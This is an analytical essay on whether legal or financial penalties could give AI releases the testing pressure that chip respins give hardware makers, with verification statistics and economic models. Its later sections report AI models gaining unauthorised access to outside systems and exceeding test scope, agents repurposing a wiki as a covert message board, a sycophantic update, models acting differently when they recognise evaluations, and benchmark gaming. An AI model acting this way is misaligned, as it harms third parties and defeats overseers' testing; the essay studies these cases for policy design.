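# Artificial forcing functions that could give AI releases the cost of a chip respin

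## What a chip respin costs and how it shapes testing

A forcing function is a cost or constraint that makes a developer test a product before release because skipping the tests would be more expensive. Chip companies face a strong one because a serious fault in a newly manufactured chip usually means they have to manufacture it again. This is called a respin, and it can cost millions of dollars and take several months. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models rarely face anything comparable. They can usually change or withdraw a faulty model within days, at little expense to themselves, so they have less reason to delay a release for another month of tests.

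AI releases have no natural equivalent of a chip respin's cost, but several kinds of rule could impose one. Courts could make a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer took care. Governments could require insurance, require an examiner to approve each model before release, or order a faulty model out of use. Customers or regulators could demand a warranty, or a deposit that the developer loses if a fault turns up. Each of these copies some part of the respin, so designing or judging one requires knowing what a respin costs, who pays, and how much good testing it produces.

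### From finished design to working chip

Engineers first write a chip as code that specifies how data moves through the circuit on each clock cycle. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production. Verification, the industry's term for testing and proving that a design does what it should, starts while the chip is still only code. In simulation, a test program feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. In formal verification, software proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, or finds a counterexample. One full round of simulation on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours.

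The engineers then freeze the code, turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires, check the layout against timing, power and manufacturing rules, and send the finished file to the factory, a step called tape-out. Until then, they can correct a mistake by editing the design and rerunning the tests.

After tape-out, the factory prints the chip layer by layer, and each layer needs its own mask, a patterned plate that works like a stencil. The most advanced chips have more than 60 layers, and a chip's masks together are called a mask set. In mid-2022 SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the price of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the older 90- to 45-nanometre processes, above $1 million at 28 nanometres, above $10 million at 7, and around $40 million at 3. Making the wafers takes another three to four months. The company must wait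 until then to get first silicon, the first physical copies of the chip, and find out on real circuit boards about problems that didn't show up in simulation.

If a fault turns up at this stage, engineers have to trace the cause, correct the design, verify it again, order new masks, run new wafers and package the results. The new masks often cost less than the full $40 million, which is closer to a maximum than to the usual charge, because a respin may need them only for the layers that changed. SemiAnalysis says a respin needs at least some new masks, generally for the critical layers.

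For a large company, the delay from a respin matters more than the price of new masks. SemiAnalysis judged the revised masks a minor expense for Intel, which sells enough chips to absorb it, but considered the delay serious. Intel first powered on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020. Two years later it had produced twelve versions, and the chip was still not ready to ship in volume. In the market for AI chips, according to Wong and colleagues, even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars.

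SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that brought out 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million in total, including software. A complete second mask set at $10 million would add 13 to 20 percent to such a company's total spending, during months when it had nothing to sell.

The company that made the mistake pays for it within months, before the chip has earned anything, and no court or regulator has to force it to. A manager considering another month of verification can compare the cost of that month with a large, near-term loss that is fairly easy to estimate.

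### How much testing the respin buys

The best figures on how chip companies respond to respin costs come from the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, ran with Wilson Research Group. Of its 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on reprogrammable ones. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

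Other accounts put verification's share of the work higher. Wong and colleagues give up to 70% of total project effort, depending on the design. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the survey, explained in Siemens' *Part 3* (2022) that he does not ask engineers directly how much effort verification takes, because nearly every article on the subject opens with "seventy percent" and the phrase has biased the answers. He added that the figure had no credible source. Three years later, however, in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he wrote that 60 to 70 percent of engineering effort belongs in verification, and cited the survey.

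Verification may take up both about half of a project's time and about 70% of its engineering effort, since time and effort are different quantities. Siemens' *Part 8* (2022) reported about one verification engineer for every design engineer on custom chips, and found that the designers spent 49% of their hours on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about three quarters of all engineering time. This estimate is rough because it treats a team's peak size as its average size, but it shows how both figures can be right.

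Despite all this work, first-silicon success, where the first manufactured version is good enough for production, is still uncommon. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of the custom-chip respondents reported it in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024.

The 5% figure may be biased. Siemens sells verification tools and gains when chip companies worry about verification. Siemens says that it wrote the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 round, while Wilson Research Group carried out the survey. The 2026 round also had an especially large share of participants working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Sampling error is a smaller concern. The figure represents 16 of 320 projects, so if chance were the only source of error, the true figure would probably be between about 3% and 8%.

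The longer trend is less reliable because Siemens changed how it recruited participants. Up to 2022 it used industry lists, which included the members of its own training site. From 2024 a commercial sample provider found people and screened them for relevant experience, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). (Siemens' 2024 report on reprogrammable chips contradicts this by describing a random draw from purchased industry lists.) Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) reports a success rate of about 30% for two decades, then 24% in 2022. Some of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore be due to surveying different people. The fall from 14.4% to 5% occurred under the new method, although an unusual number of respondents left some questions blank in 2024.

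Even on a generous reading of the numbers, most custom chips need at least one respin, even though the industry faces a severe natural penalty for error and spends about half its project time on verification.

Part of the explanation is that engineers check each piece of a chip separately. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct, the formal proofs pass and the software starts up in emulation, but the finished product still fails when hardware, firmware and real workloads are combined. Foster lists several changes that happened together and could have caused the recent fall, including more processors on each chip and more embedded software, but says the survey cannot identify any one of them as the cause.

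Another part of the explanation is that some companies accept respins. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an executive at Synopsys, a rival of Siemens, who said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Companies that design leading-edge chips for their own use budget for them from the start. This can be sensible for a firm in a hurry, because another half-year of simulation also delays the product, and real silicon exposes faults that simulation is too slow to reach. The cost of delay therefore gives companies a reason both to avoid respins and to tape out early.

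This does not mean the testing is useless. The survey counts chips that needed another version, but not the faults that engineers removed before tape-out, so it cannot show how much worse the first silicon would have been with half the effort. Anyone hoping to recreate the pressure of a respin for AI releases should expect more testing effort, but should not promise that the effort will produce sound releases.

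### Custom chips against reprogrammable ones

Reprogrammable chips offer a fairly close comparison for isolating the effect of the respin penalty, because similar engineers do roughly similar work without it. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is made as a general-purpose grid of logic, and the buyer loads a design into it. If the design has a fault, the buyer can load a corrected one, often after the product has gone to customers, so the design team never pays for a mask set or waits for a respin.

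If the cost of a respin drives testing, we would expect FPGA teams to verify less than chip teams and let more faults through. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives figures for both groups from a survey of 1,492 participants.

| | Custom chips | FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of project time on verification, 2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Share of project time on verification, 2020 | 56% | 51% |
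| Design engineers at peak, 2020 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Verification engineers at peak, 2020 | 11.4 | 4 |
| Designers' own time spent on verification, 2020 | 47% | 47% |
| Projects behind schedule, 2020 | 68% | 68% |

The FPGA teams verified only a little less than the custom-chip teams. The share of project time they spent on verification was 11 percentage points lower in 2014 and 5 points lower in 2020. By the same rough arithmetic as before, verification took about 75% of engineers' time on custom chips and 72% on FPGAs. FPGAs were just as reprogrammable in 2020 as in 2014, so something else must have pushed their teams to test more. Growing complexity is the obvious candidate. According to Siemens, demand for FPGA verification engineers rose by 38% between 2012 and 2022 and demand for FPGA designers by 18%, although the share of FPGA project time spent on verification fell slightly in 2022.

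Foster found that 83% of FPGA projects in 2020 let non-trivial bugs escape into production. Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) put the figure at 87%, and escapes rose again in 2026. The 2024 report attributes much of this to habit. Many FPGA teams do little verification before they load the design onto a real device in the laboratory, as one would expect where a second attempt is cheap. This approach worked well for simpler designs but works badly for today's larger ones.

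In 2024, 13% of FPGA projects reached production without a serious bug and 14% of custom chips worked first time. These figures measure different events, so their similarity doesn't show that the respin makes no difference. A company can correct a fault in a custom chip's first silicon in the laboratory, before anyone buys the product, whereas an FPGA bug in production has already reached the customer. Siemens' *Part 2* (2022) says that FPGA projects have no equivalent of the respin count. Because the survey publishes no figure for bugs that custom chips carry into production, it can't show whether their buyers end up with fewer faults.

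The groups differ in other ways too. FPGA teams are less than half the size, and they do not have to get the silicon itself right, since the chip's manufacturer has already done so. Repairs can still be expensive for them in military and aerospace work, where opening a system to update its FPGA means validating the entire system again.

In this comparison, teams that face respins spend a somewhat larger share of their time on verification, as we would expect if respins act as a forcing function. The difference is a few percentage points and could come from the respin, the kind of chip, or both. It does not support the idea that developers who can patch their products do almost no testing, or that a respin-sized penalty would multiply the testing they do.

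### When a fault gets past the factory

A company pays for a respin when it finds a fault before selling the chip. Some faults are found only after the chip is on sale, as happened with Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that the Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Its division circuit used a table of stored values that was missing some entries. Very few pairs of numbers triggered the error, and the chip had passed Intel's tests.

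Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered a new chip to any owner who asked and took a charge of $475 million. The expense came mainly from the number of faulty chips already in people's computers, which Intel could not fix remotely, and much less from correcting the design. Intel made the exchange under pressure from customers and the press, without an order from any regulator.

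### What it costs to undo an AI release

Most commercial AI models run on computers that the developer controls, and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can change the product for everyone at once. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can add a filter, usually a second, smaller model that blocks certain requests or answers. It can train the model a little further on examples of the behaviour it wants. Or it can send users' requests to the previous version, which it normally still has.

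OpenAI used two of these in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, some testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and the company went ahead. On the 27th it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on the 28th it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published no figure for the cost. The visible losses were some engineers' time, an update that it had to redo, and a week of bad press.

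A chip respin scraps masks and wafers, but an AI developer who rolls back a release still has both versions of the model. The large training run behind them, which is the most expensive part of the product, also keeps its value. The nearest AI counterpart to a respin would be retraining a model from the start, which at the frontier can take months and cost far more than a mask set. Developers seldom have to do this, since a filter or some further training usually lets them keep selling the model they have.

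Cheap repairs to a released model do not always work well. Filters use extra computing power on every request and refuse some harmless ones, further training can disturb behaviour that was fine before, and users often find a new wording that gets round a patch. A rollback does not help anyone the model has already harmed. But users bear much of the burden of these problems, and developers give it little weight when deciding how long to test. In his 2025 article for Siemens, Foster describes the software habit that newcomers to the chip industry have to unlearn as "ship fast, patch later", and this habit makes financial sense for a developer with a hosted model.

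There are exceptions. A government can force a model out of use, and the developer then loses sales much as a chipmaker does during a respin. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's two most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. It can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer's position resembles Intel's in 1994, with a fault in thousands of machines it does not control, except that no custom or rule obliges the developer to pay for replacements.

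## The size and form an artificial cost would need

Charging an AI developer $40 million for every flawed release, about the price of a full mask set at 3 nanometres, might change very little. If the developer pays in only one case out of ten, or pays six years later, or has an insurer to pay for it, it has far less to fear than a chip company has from a respin. The form of the respin matters as well as its price, and six features do most of the work:

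1. The cost is nearly certain once a fault exists. A chip that doesn't work can't ship, even if nobody outside the company ever hears of the fault.
2. It falls due soon, usually within months.
3. The fault itself triggers it. Nobody has to come to harm first.
4. It lands on the party that decides how much to test.
5. That party can't easily pass it on to an insurer, a supplier or a customer.
6. It is large beside what the company would gain by releasing early.

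These six conditions are a test for any rule meant to have the same effect as a respin. Even the respin doesn't fully meet them, since engineers can work around some faults in firmware and some chipmakers plan for several respins.

The cost of rolling back a hosted AI model meets several of the criteria for an effective forcing function. It falls immediately on the developer, who decides how much to test and can't pass the cost on to anyone else. It falls short mainly because it is too small. It is also uncertain, because a developer can leave a fault in place if too few users complain.

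### Why the trigger and the timing matter

The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses an example to show the advantage of charging before anyone is hurt. An act would gain someone 50 but has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. It does 100 of harm on average, so society is better off without it. If the law makes people pay only when harm occurs, they must have at least 500 to lose for the threat to deter them. If the law charges 100 for the act itself, whether or not harm follows, they need only 50.

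A developer whose flawed model would only occasionally cause a disaster is in a similar position. A charge on the flaw can be much smaller than the damages for the disaster and deter just as well, so it can work on companies that could never pay those damages. But someone has to find the flaw without a victim to report it. Shavell also notes that penalties for harm are needed less often, and that harm is itself evidence that an act was dangerous.

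If a cost is imposed only after harm occurs, it usually has to wait for a court ruling too. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Some claims are never filed because the victim may not learn that AI was involved, as when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The delay matters more if managers care mostly about the next few quarters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes short-term profit among the pressures that can lead companies to take too little care.

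Most of the six features affect the expected private cost (E), which is the average amount, in today's money, that a developer can expect to pay for a flawed release. Suppose a developer pays the $40 million charge for one flawed release in ten, five years after the release. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, E is 40 × 0.1 × 0.62, or about $2.5 million. Lawmakers could restore E to $40 million by raising the charge to about $640 million, but only if the developer could pay that much.

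### How much testing a given cost buys

Suppose a developer spends v on verification. With no testing, its release has a chance p0 of being flawed. Testing removes a constant share of the remaining chance for each dollar spent, at a rate k, so the chance after spending v is p0·e^(−kv). The developer wants to make the sum of its testing bill and its expected loss as small as possible:

v + E·p0·e^(−kv)

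One more dollar of testing costs a dollar and reduces the expected loss by k·E·p0·e^(−kv) dollars. The developer should keep testing until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the best amount to spend:

v* = ln(k·E·p0) / k

If E is below 1/(k·p0), even the first dollar of testing saves less than a dollar, so the developer does best to spend nothing. Above that threshold, the developer does best to test until the chance that a flaw remains falls to 1/(k·E).

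If p0 is 0.8 and k is 0.1 per $1 million, each further $1 million of testing removes roughly a tenth of the remaining chance of a flaw, and the threshold is $12.5 million. These numbers are made up to illustrate the logic.

| Expected private cost (E) | Best spending on testing (v*) | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a rollback) | $0 | 80% |
| $10 million | $0 | 80% |
| $20 million | $4.7 million | 50% |
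| $40 million (a respin) | $11.6 million | 25% |
| $80 million | $18.6 million | 12.5% |
| $400 million | $34.7 million | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | $43.8 million | 1% |

A rule that raised the expected cost, E, from $1 million to $10 million would lead to no testing. Above the threshold, each doubling of E adds $6.9 million of testing and halves the remaining chance of a flaw. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an E of $1 billion, 25 times that of a chip respin.

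The sharp threshold is the least realistic part of the model. Teams working on reprogrammable chips face no respin, yet they test nearly as much as custom-chip teams. Any company has customers to keep and has to test a product enough to make it work. It is safer to read v as the testing a developer does beyond that minimum. E should then include any new charge and everything else a flaw would cost the developer, such as lost customers.

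Economists of computer security use much the same model. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data, given the chance of a breach and the loss it would cause. For two broad families of assumptions about how well protection works, the answer never exceeded 37% of the expected loss. The respin example fits this limit, since the developer spends $11.6 million against an expected loss of $32 million, or 36%. Under this limit, a rule must create an expected loss at least 2.7 times the spending on testing it aims to produce, and usually more. The limit isn't universal. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) cites mathematicians who extended it to many other cases, but also two papers with counterexamples.

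The result also depends heavily on how well the tests work. If k were half as large, a $40 million cost would lead the developer to spend $9.4 million on extra testing and leave a 50% chance of a flaw. If k were twice as large, the developer would spend $9.3 million and leave a 12.5% chance. At a k of 0.03, it would do no extra testing. Gordon and Loeb similarly found that, under some of their assumptions, a company should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable data because protecting it costs too much.

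This may explain why most custom chips still need a respin despite the strong penalty and so much testing, since the remaining faults are very hard to find. Under the model, better tests also seem to deserve as much attention as bigger penalties. In the example, doubling k reduces the chance of a flaw exactly as much as doubling E, with half as much spending on testing.

Goel and Okumoto published a formula of the same form in 1980 for deciding when to stop testing software and release it. It weighs the cost of another day of testing against the extra cost of fixing a fault after release. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella write that most such formulas have gone unused or untested. They tried this one on a record of 397 software faults, updating the estimate as the faults came in, as a real team would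 have to. Releasing at the formula's first recommendation cost 21% more than releasing at the best moment. Waiting until about forty checks had passed cut the excess to 0.3%. So a developer with a good reason to test may still stop too soon, because it doesn't know how many faults are left.

### The gain from releasing early

The model so far includes only the direct cost of testing, but testing also delays the release. Suppose each $1 million of testing causes enough delay to lose another $1 million in sales. Testing then costs twice as much, and the threshold doubles to $25 million. With a $40 million respin, it is now worth spending only $4.7 million on testing, which leaves a 50% chance of a flaw. The artificial cost therefore has to be large relative to the gain from releasing early, and a fixed charge would have less effect as the market became more valuable.

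Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says AI developers are in an existential race for market share. If that is right, a month's lead could be worth far more than a month of testing costs.

Cheap patches add to the temptation to release early. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can release a product with bugs and repair it afterwards. When two such companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and receive better support later.

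*Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 research note, models a vendor that hosts its own software and so bears more of the cost of its defects. In the model, this vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, yet it makes a larger profit. Moving costs onto developers may therefore not be enough to make them more careful if the same business arrangement also makes early release more profitable. This is a theoretical result, but most commercial AI models are hosted in this way.

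### Charging before harm or after it

Lawmakers also have to decide when the charge should arise. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) is the standard comparison of liability, which makes a party pay after it has caused harm, and safety regulation, which constrains it beforehand. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

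Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because companies choose their own precautions and pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this argument for AI in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They think developers are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions, and that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. But officials sometimes know more. Shavell gives the example of an insecticide that the state knows causes cancer but its user does not. A government with secret intelligence about biological weapons might likewise understand some of a model's dangers better than its developer does.

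Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, because the company must follow the rule either way. Liability is often cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurs. Shavell thought existing law was broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

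*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the trade-off mathematically. If a party causes harm h, has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q, it expects to pay q times the smaller of h and y. This expected payment is E in the developer's formula. The regulator's weakness in this model is that it can't tell the parties apart and has to set one standard for all.

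In the shared example, suppose one developer's flaw would do $20 million of harm and another's would do $380 million. Both can pay in full, and the regulator knows only that the average is $200 million. The last column adds the cost of testing to the expected harm.

| Rule | Testing by the safer developer | Testing by the riskier developer | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $4.7m | $34.1m | $29.4m |
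| One testing standard for both | $27.7m | $27.7m | $37.7m |
| Liability, paid in half of cases | $0 | $27.2m | $31.6m |
| Liability, paid in a tenth of cases | $0 | $11.1m | $63.6m |
| Minimum of $4.7m, plus liability paid in half of cases | $4.7m | $27.2m | $31.0m |

The single standard makes the safer developer do nearly six times too much testing and lets the riskier one do too little. Liability leads the riskier developer to test more, but it becomes much worse than the standard when few victims recover damages. With these numbers, the two are equally good if developers pay in about 26% of cases.

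A low minimum standard combined with liability works better than either alone, as Shavell found more generally. The standard constrains developers that liability would not influence, and liability leads riskier developers to exceed it. Liability adds nothing, however, where lawsuits are so rare, or companies so poor, that it would lead nobody to exceed the standard. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about taxes on risky activity, which is that liability should be used fully and a tax added only to make up for the lawsuits that nobody brings.

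A respin falls between these two systems because it comes after the company has sent the design to the factory, but usually before anyone has been harmed. A charge on a flawed AI release could apply at the same stage. Officials would not have to prescribe tests in advance or rely on a victim to sue, but they would need a reliable way to establish that the release was flawed.

### Private cost and social cost

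A charge could pass all six parts of the test and still lead developers to test too much or too little. The price of a respin depends on masks, wafers and lost sales, and nobody set it to reflect the harm that a faulty product does to the public. The two differ even for chips, because when a late processor loses sales to a rival, its designer loses more than society does.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* divides the social cost of a breach into the company's private cost and the cost to everyone else. The same division applies to a flawed AI release. Suppose a flaw would do $1 billion of harm in total, and a rule imposes an expected cost of $40 million on the developer. The developer spends $11.6 million on testing, which leaves a 25% chance of a flaw and $250 million of expected harm. Another $32 million of testing would cut the expected harm to $10 million. If the flaw would do only $5 million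 of harm, the same rule makes the developer spend $11.6 million to prevent less than $3 million of expected harm.

Developers can test too much, since delay also keeps a useful product from people. Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. In the later journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, they explain that a larger market gives a firm more reason to release early, because a patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million. A monopolist that keeps its price high has fewer customers and so less reason to release early and patch.

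But these models cover only sellers and their customers. Customers who expect bugs can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, which gives sellers some reason to care, but bystanders have no such influence. Trout therefore thinks outside pressure is most needed for catastrophic accidents that injure people who didn't buy the product.

E should therefore equal the full social cost of the flaw, and a rule should add only the part the developer does not already bear. Shavell treats a fine as a transfer of money, which uses up few resources, so a fine could in principle create this pressure with fewer resources than a respin, which consumes wafers and months of engineers' work.

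Nobody will know the social cost exactly, but in this model guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. If a flaw would do $200 million of harm, setting E ten times too high wastes about $14 million on testing. Setting it ten times too low saves $23 million of testing but adds $90 million of expected harm, a net loss of about $67 million. The calculation assumes that the developer releases the AI model either way, but a high enough charge could lead it to cancel a useful product. The calculation also becomes unreliable for catastrophes, which Gordon and Loeb excluded from their own model because people do not treat the risk of ruin as they treat an ordinary loss of the same average size.

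## Deciding when a release has failed

A chip company tests a new chip on a bench against a written specification. If the chip's behavior differs from the specification, the chip has a fault, and the company can prove it by repeating the test. Nobody has written a complete specification for a general-purpose AI model. The model has to respond to anything a user can put into words, it may answer the same request differently the second time, and people disagree about which answers are acceptable. Some faults show up only after an unusual request, or late in a long task whose record nobody reads.

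A rule that charges developers for flawed releases needs a trigger, an event that counts as proof of a flaw. Lawmakers could choose harm proved in court, a reported incident, a failed outside test, a bypass of the model's safeguards, a broken promise in the developer's safety framework, or missing test records. Any of these will miss some flawed releases and penalize some sound ones.

### How errors weaken the charge

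Suppose a trigger catches a flawed release with probability h and wrongly catches a sound one with probability f. If the charge is F and the release has a chance p of being flawed, the developer expects to pay:

F·[h·p + f·(1 − p)] = f·F + (h − f)·F·p

The developer pays the first part, f·F, no matter how much it tests. Testing lowers p, which shrinks only the second part, so E in the earlier testing formula becomes (h − f)·F.

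If a $40 million charge hits half of flawed releases and a tenth of sound ones, E falls to $16 million. With the same made-up numbers, the developer spends $2.5 million on extra testing instead of $11.6 million, and the remaining chance of a flaw is 62.5% instead of 25%. A developer whose release is certainly sound still faces an expected charge of $4 million.

The catch rate h is usually lower than it looks, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to the model and prove it. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the trigger catches only 22% of flawed releases. Even with no false alarms, E would then be $8.6 million, which is below the $12.5 million at which extra testing starts to pay.

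### Harm proved in court

Courts hear both sides and demand evidence, so this trigger should produce few false alarms. However, it relies on victims to find the flaw and misses any flaw that hasn't hurt someone yet. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write that courts cannot tell whether a medical injury came from the doctor's error or the model's, even where a doctor reviews the model's advice and makes the final decision. They expect the problem to be much worse for models that work unsupervised in many fields.

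Under this trigger, a developer benefits from preventing harm that a victim could trace to its model, but also from keeping few records and settling early on confidential terms, neither of which makes the model safer.

### Reported incidents

An incident report can arrive years before a judgment. California and the European Union already require some.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers:

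- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a high threshold of deaths or damage
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

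A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would seem to fall outside all four. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report an infrastructure failure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other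 serious harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Both laws punish a failure to report, but a developer that reports promptly owes nothing for the fault itself. Charging developers for each reported incident would give them a reason to hide incidents. If the charge were $40 million and the authorities discovered one hidden incident in four, a developer that hid an incident would expect to pay a quarter of $41 million, or about $10 million, including California's maximum penalty of $1 million. The penalty for hiding would have to exceed $120 million to make reporting cheaper. The EU's maximum fine is that large for any company with turnover above about $4 billion.

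A developer can also avoid discovering incidents by not looking for them, and one that looks can still miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The company disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, staff found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident in its own records, and an outsider without those records would have had little chance of finding it.

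OpenAI may have waited longer to disclose an incident of its own. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the company seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board.

### Failed outside tests

An outside test is the closest thing to a chip's test bench, because an evaluator can run it before anyone is harmed and repeat it if the developer disputes the result. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

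If every run had that 21% chance of showing the behaviour, a tester who ran the challenge once would have missed it about four times in five. Ten runs would have cut the chance of missing it to about one in ten. A tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a rarer fault that appears once in 10,000 runs.

The same result also shows how a developer could contest a failure. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A rule that penalises flaws in the product on sale might count this as a false alarm, while a rule about the underlying model would not. In the four earlier incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and a partner then connected them to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by the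 AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the set-up mistake rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

Outside tests also lose value if a model can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

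Recognising a test does harm mainly when it changes how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information, when they recognised a test than when they did not. Testing can therefore miss the behaviour it is meant to find, and running the same test more often will not help.

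The problem remains open. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence available only after release.

A developer can game a known test by training on similar tasks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping test questions secret and drawing them from real use. University researchers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring cars on the road instead of in the laboratory, where the cars' software could detect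 the official test.

### Safeguard bypasses

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Academics, rival companies and hobbyists all look for bypasses, so this trigger draws on far more people than any official test. Whoever finds one can usually supply the exact wording, which makes the claim easy to check. The trigger will miss bypasses found by criminals, who will keep them secret.

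False alarms are the larger difficulty, because people can bypass almost any safeguard and many bypasses give the user little of value. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the industry has no shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is, though Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are working on one. The lack of a standard mattered in June 2026 because the bypass that led to the US government's order against Anthropic also worked on eight other models, according to the company.

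Charging developers for bypasses encourages stronger safeguards, but a developer can easily strengthen them by making the model refuse more harmless requests. It can also avoid charges by forbidding outside testing in its terms of service or paying people who find bypasses to stay silent.

### Broken promises and what reviewers can see

Many developers publish a safety framework that says which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. California's Act lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. Employees and outside reviewers are the most likely to notice a breach. Using a breach as the trigger misses any danger the framework leaves out and can penalise a harmless departure from an outdated procedure.

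The easiest way to game this trigger is to promise less. Calvin's list includes Anthropic dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development and creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Whatever the reason, a large charge for broken promises would encourage every developer to make similar changes.

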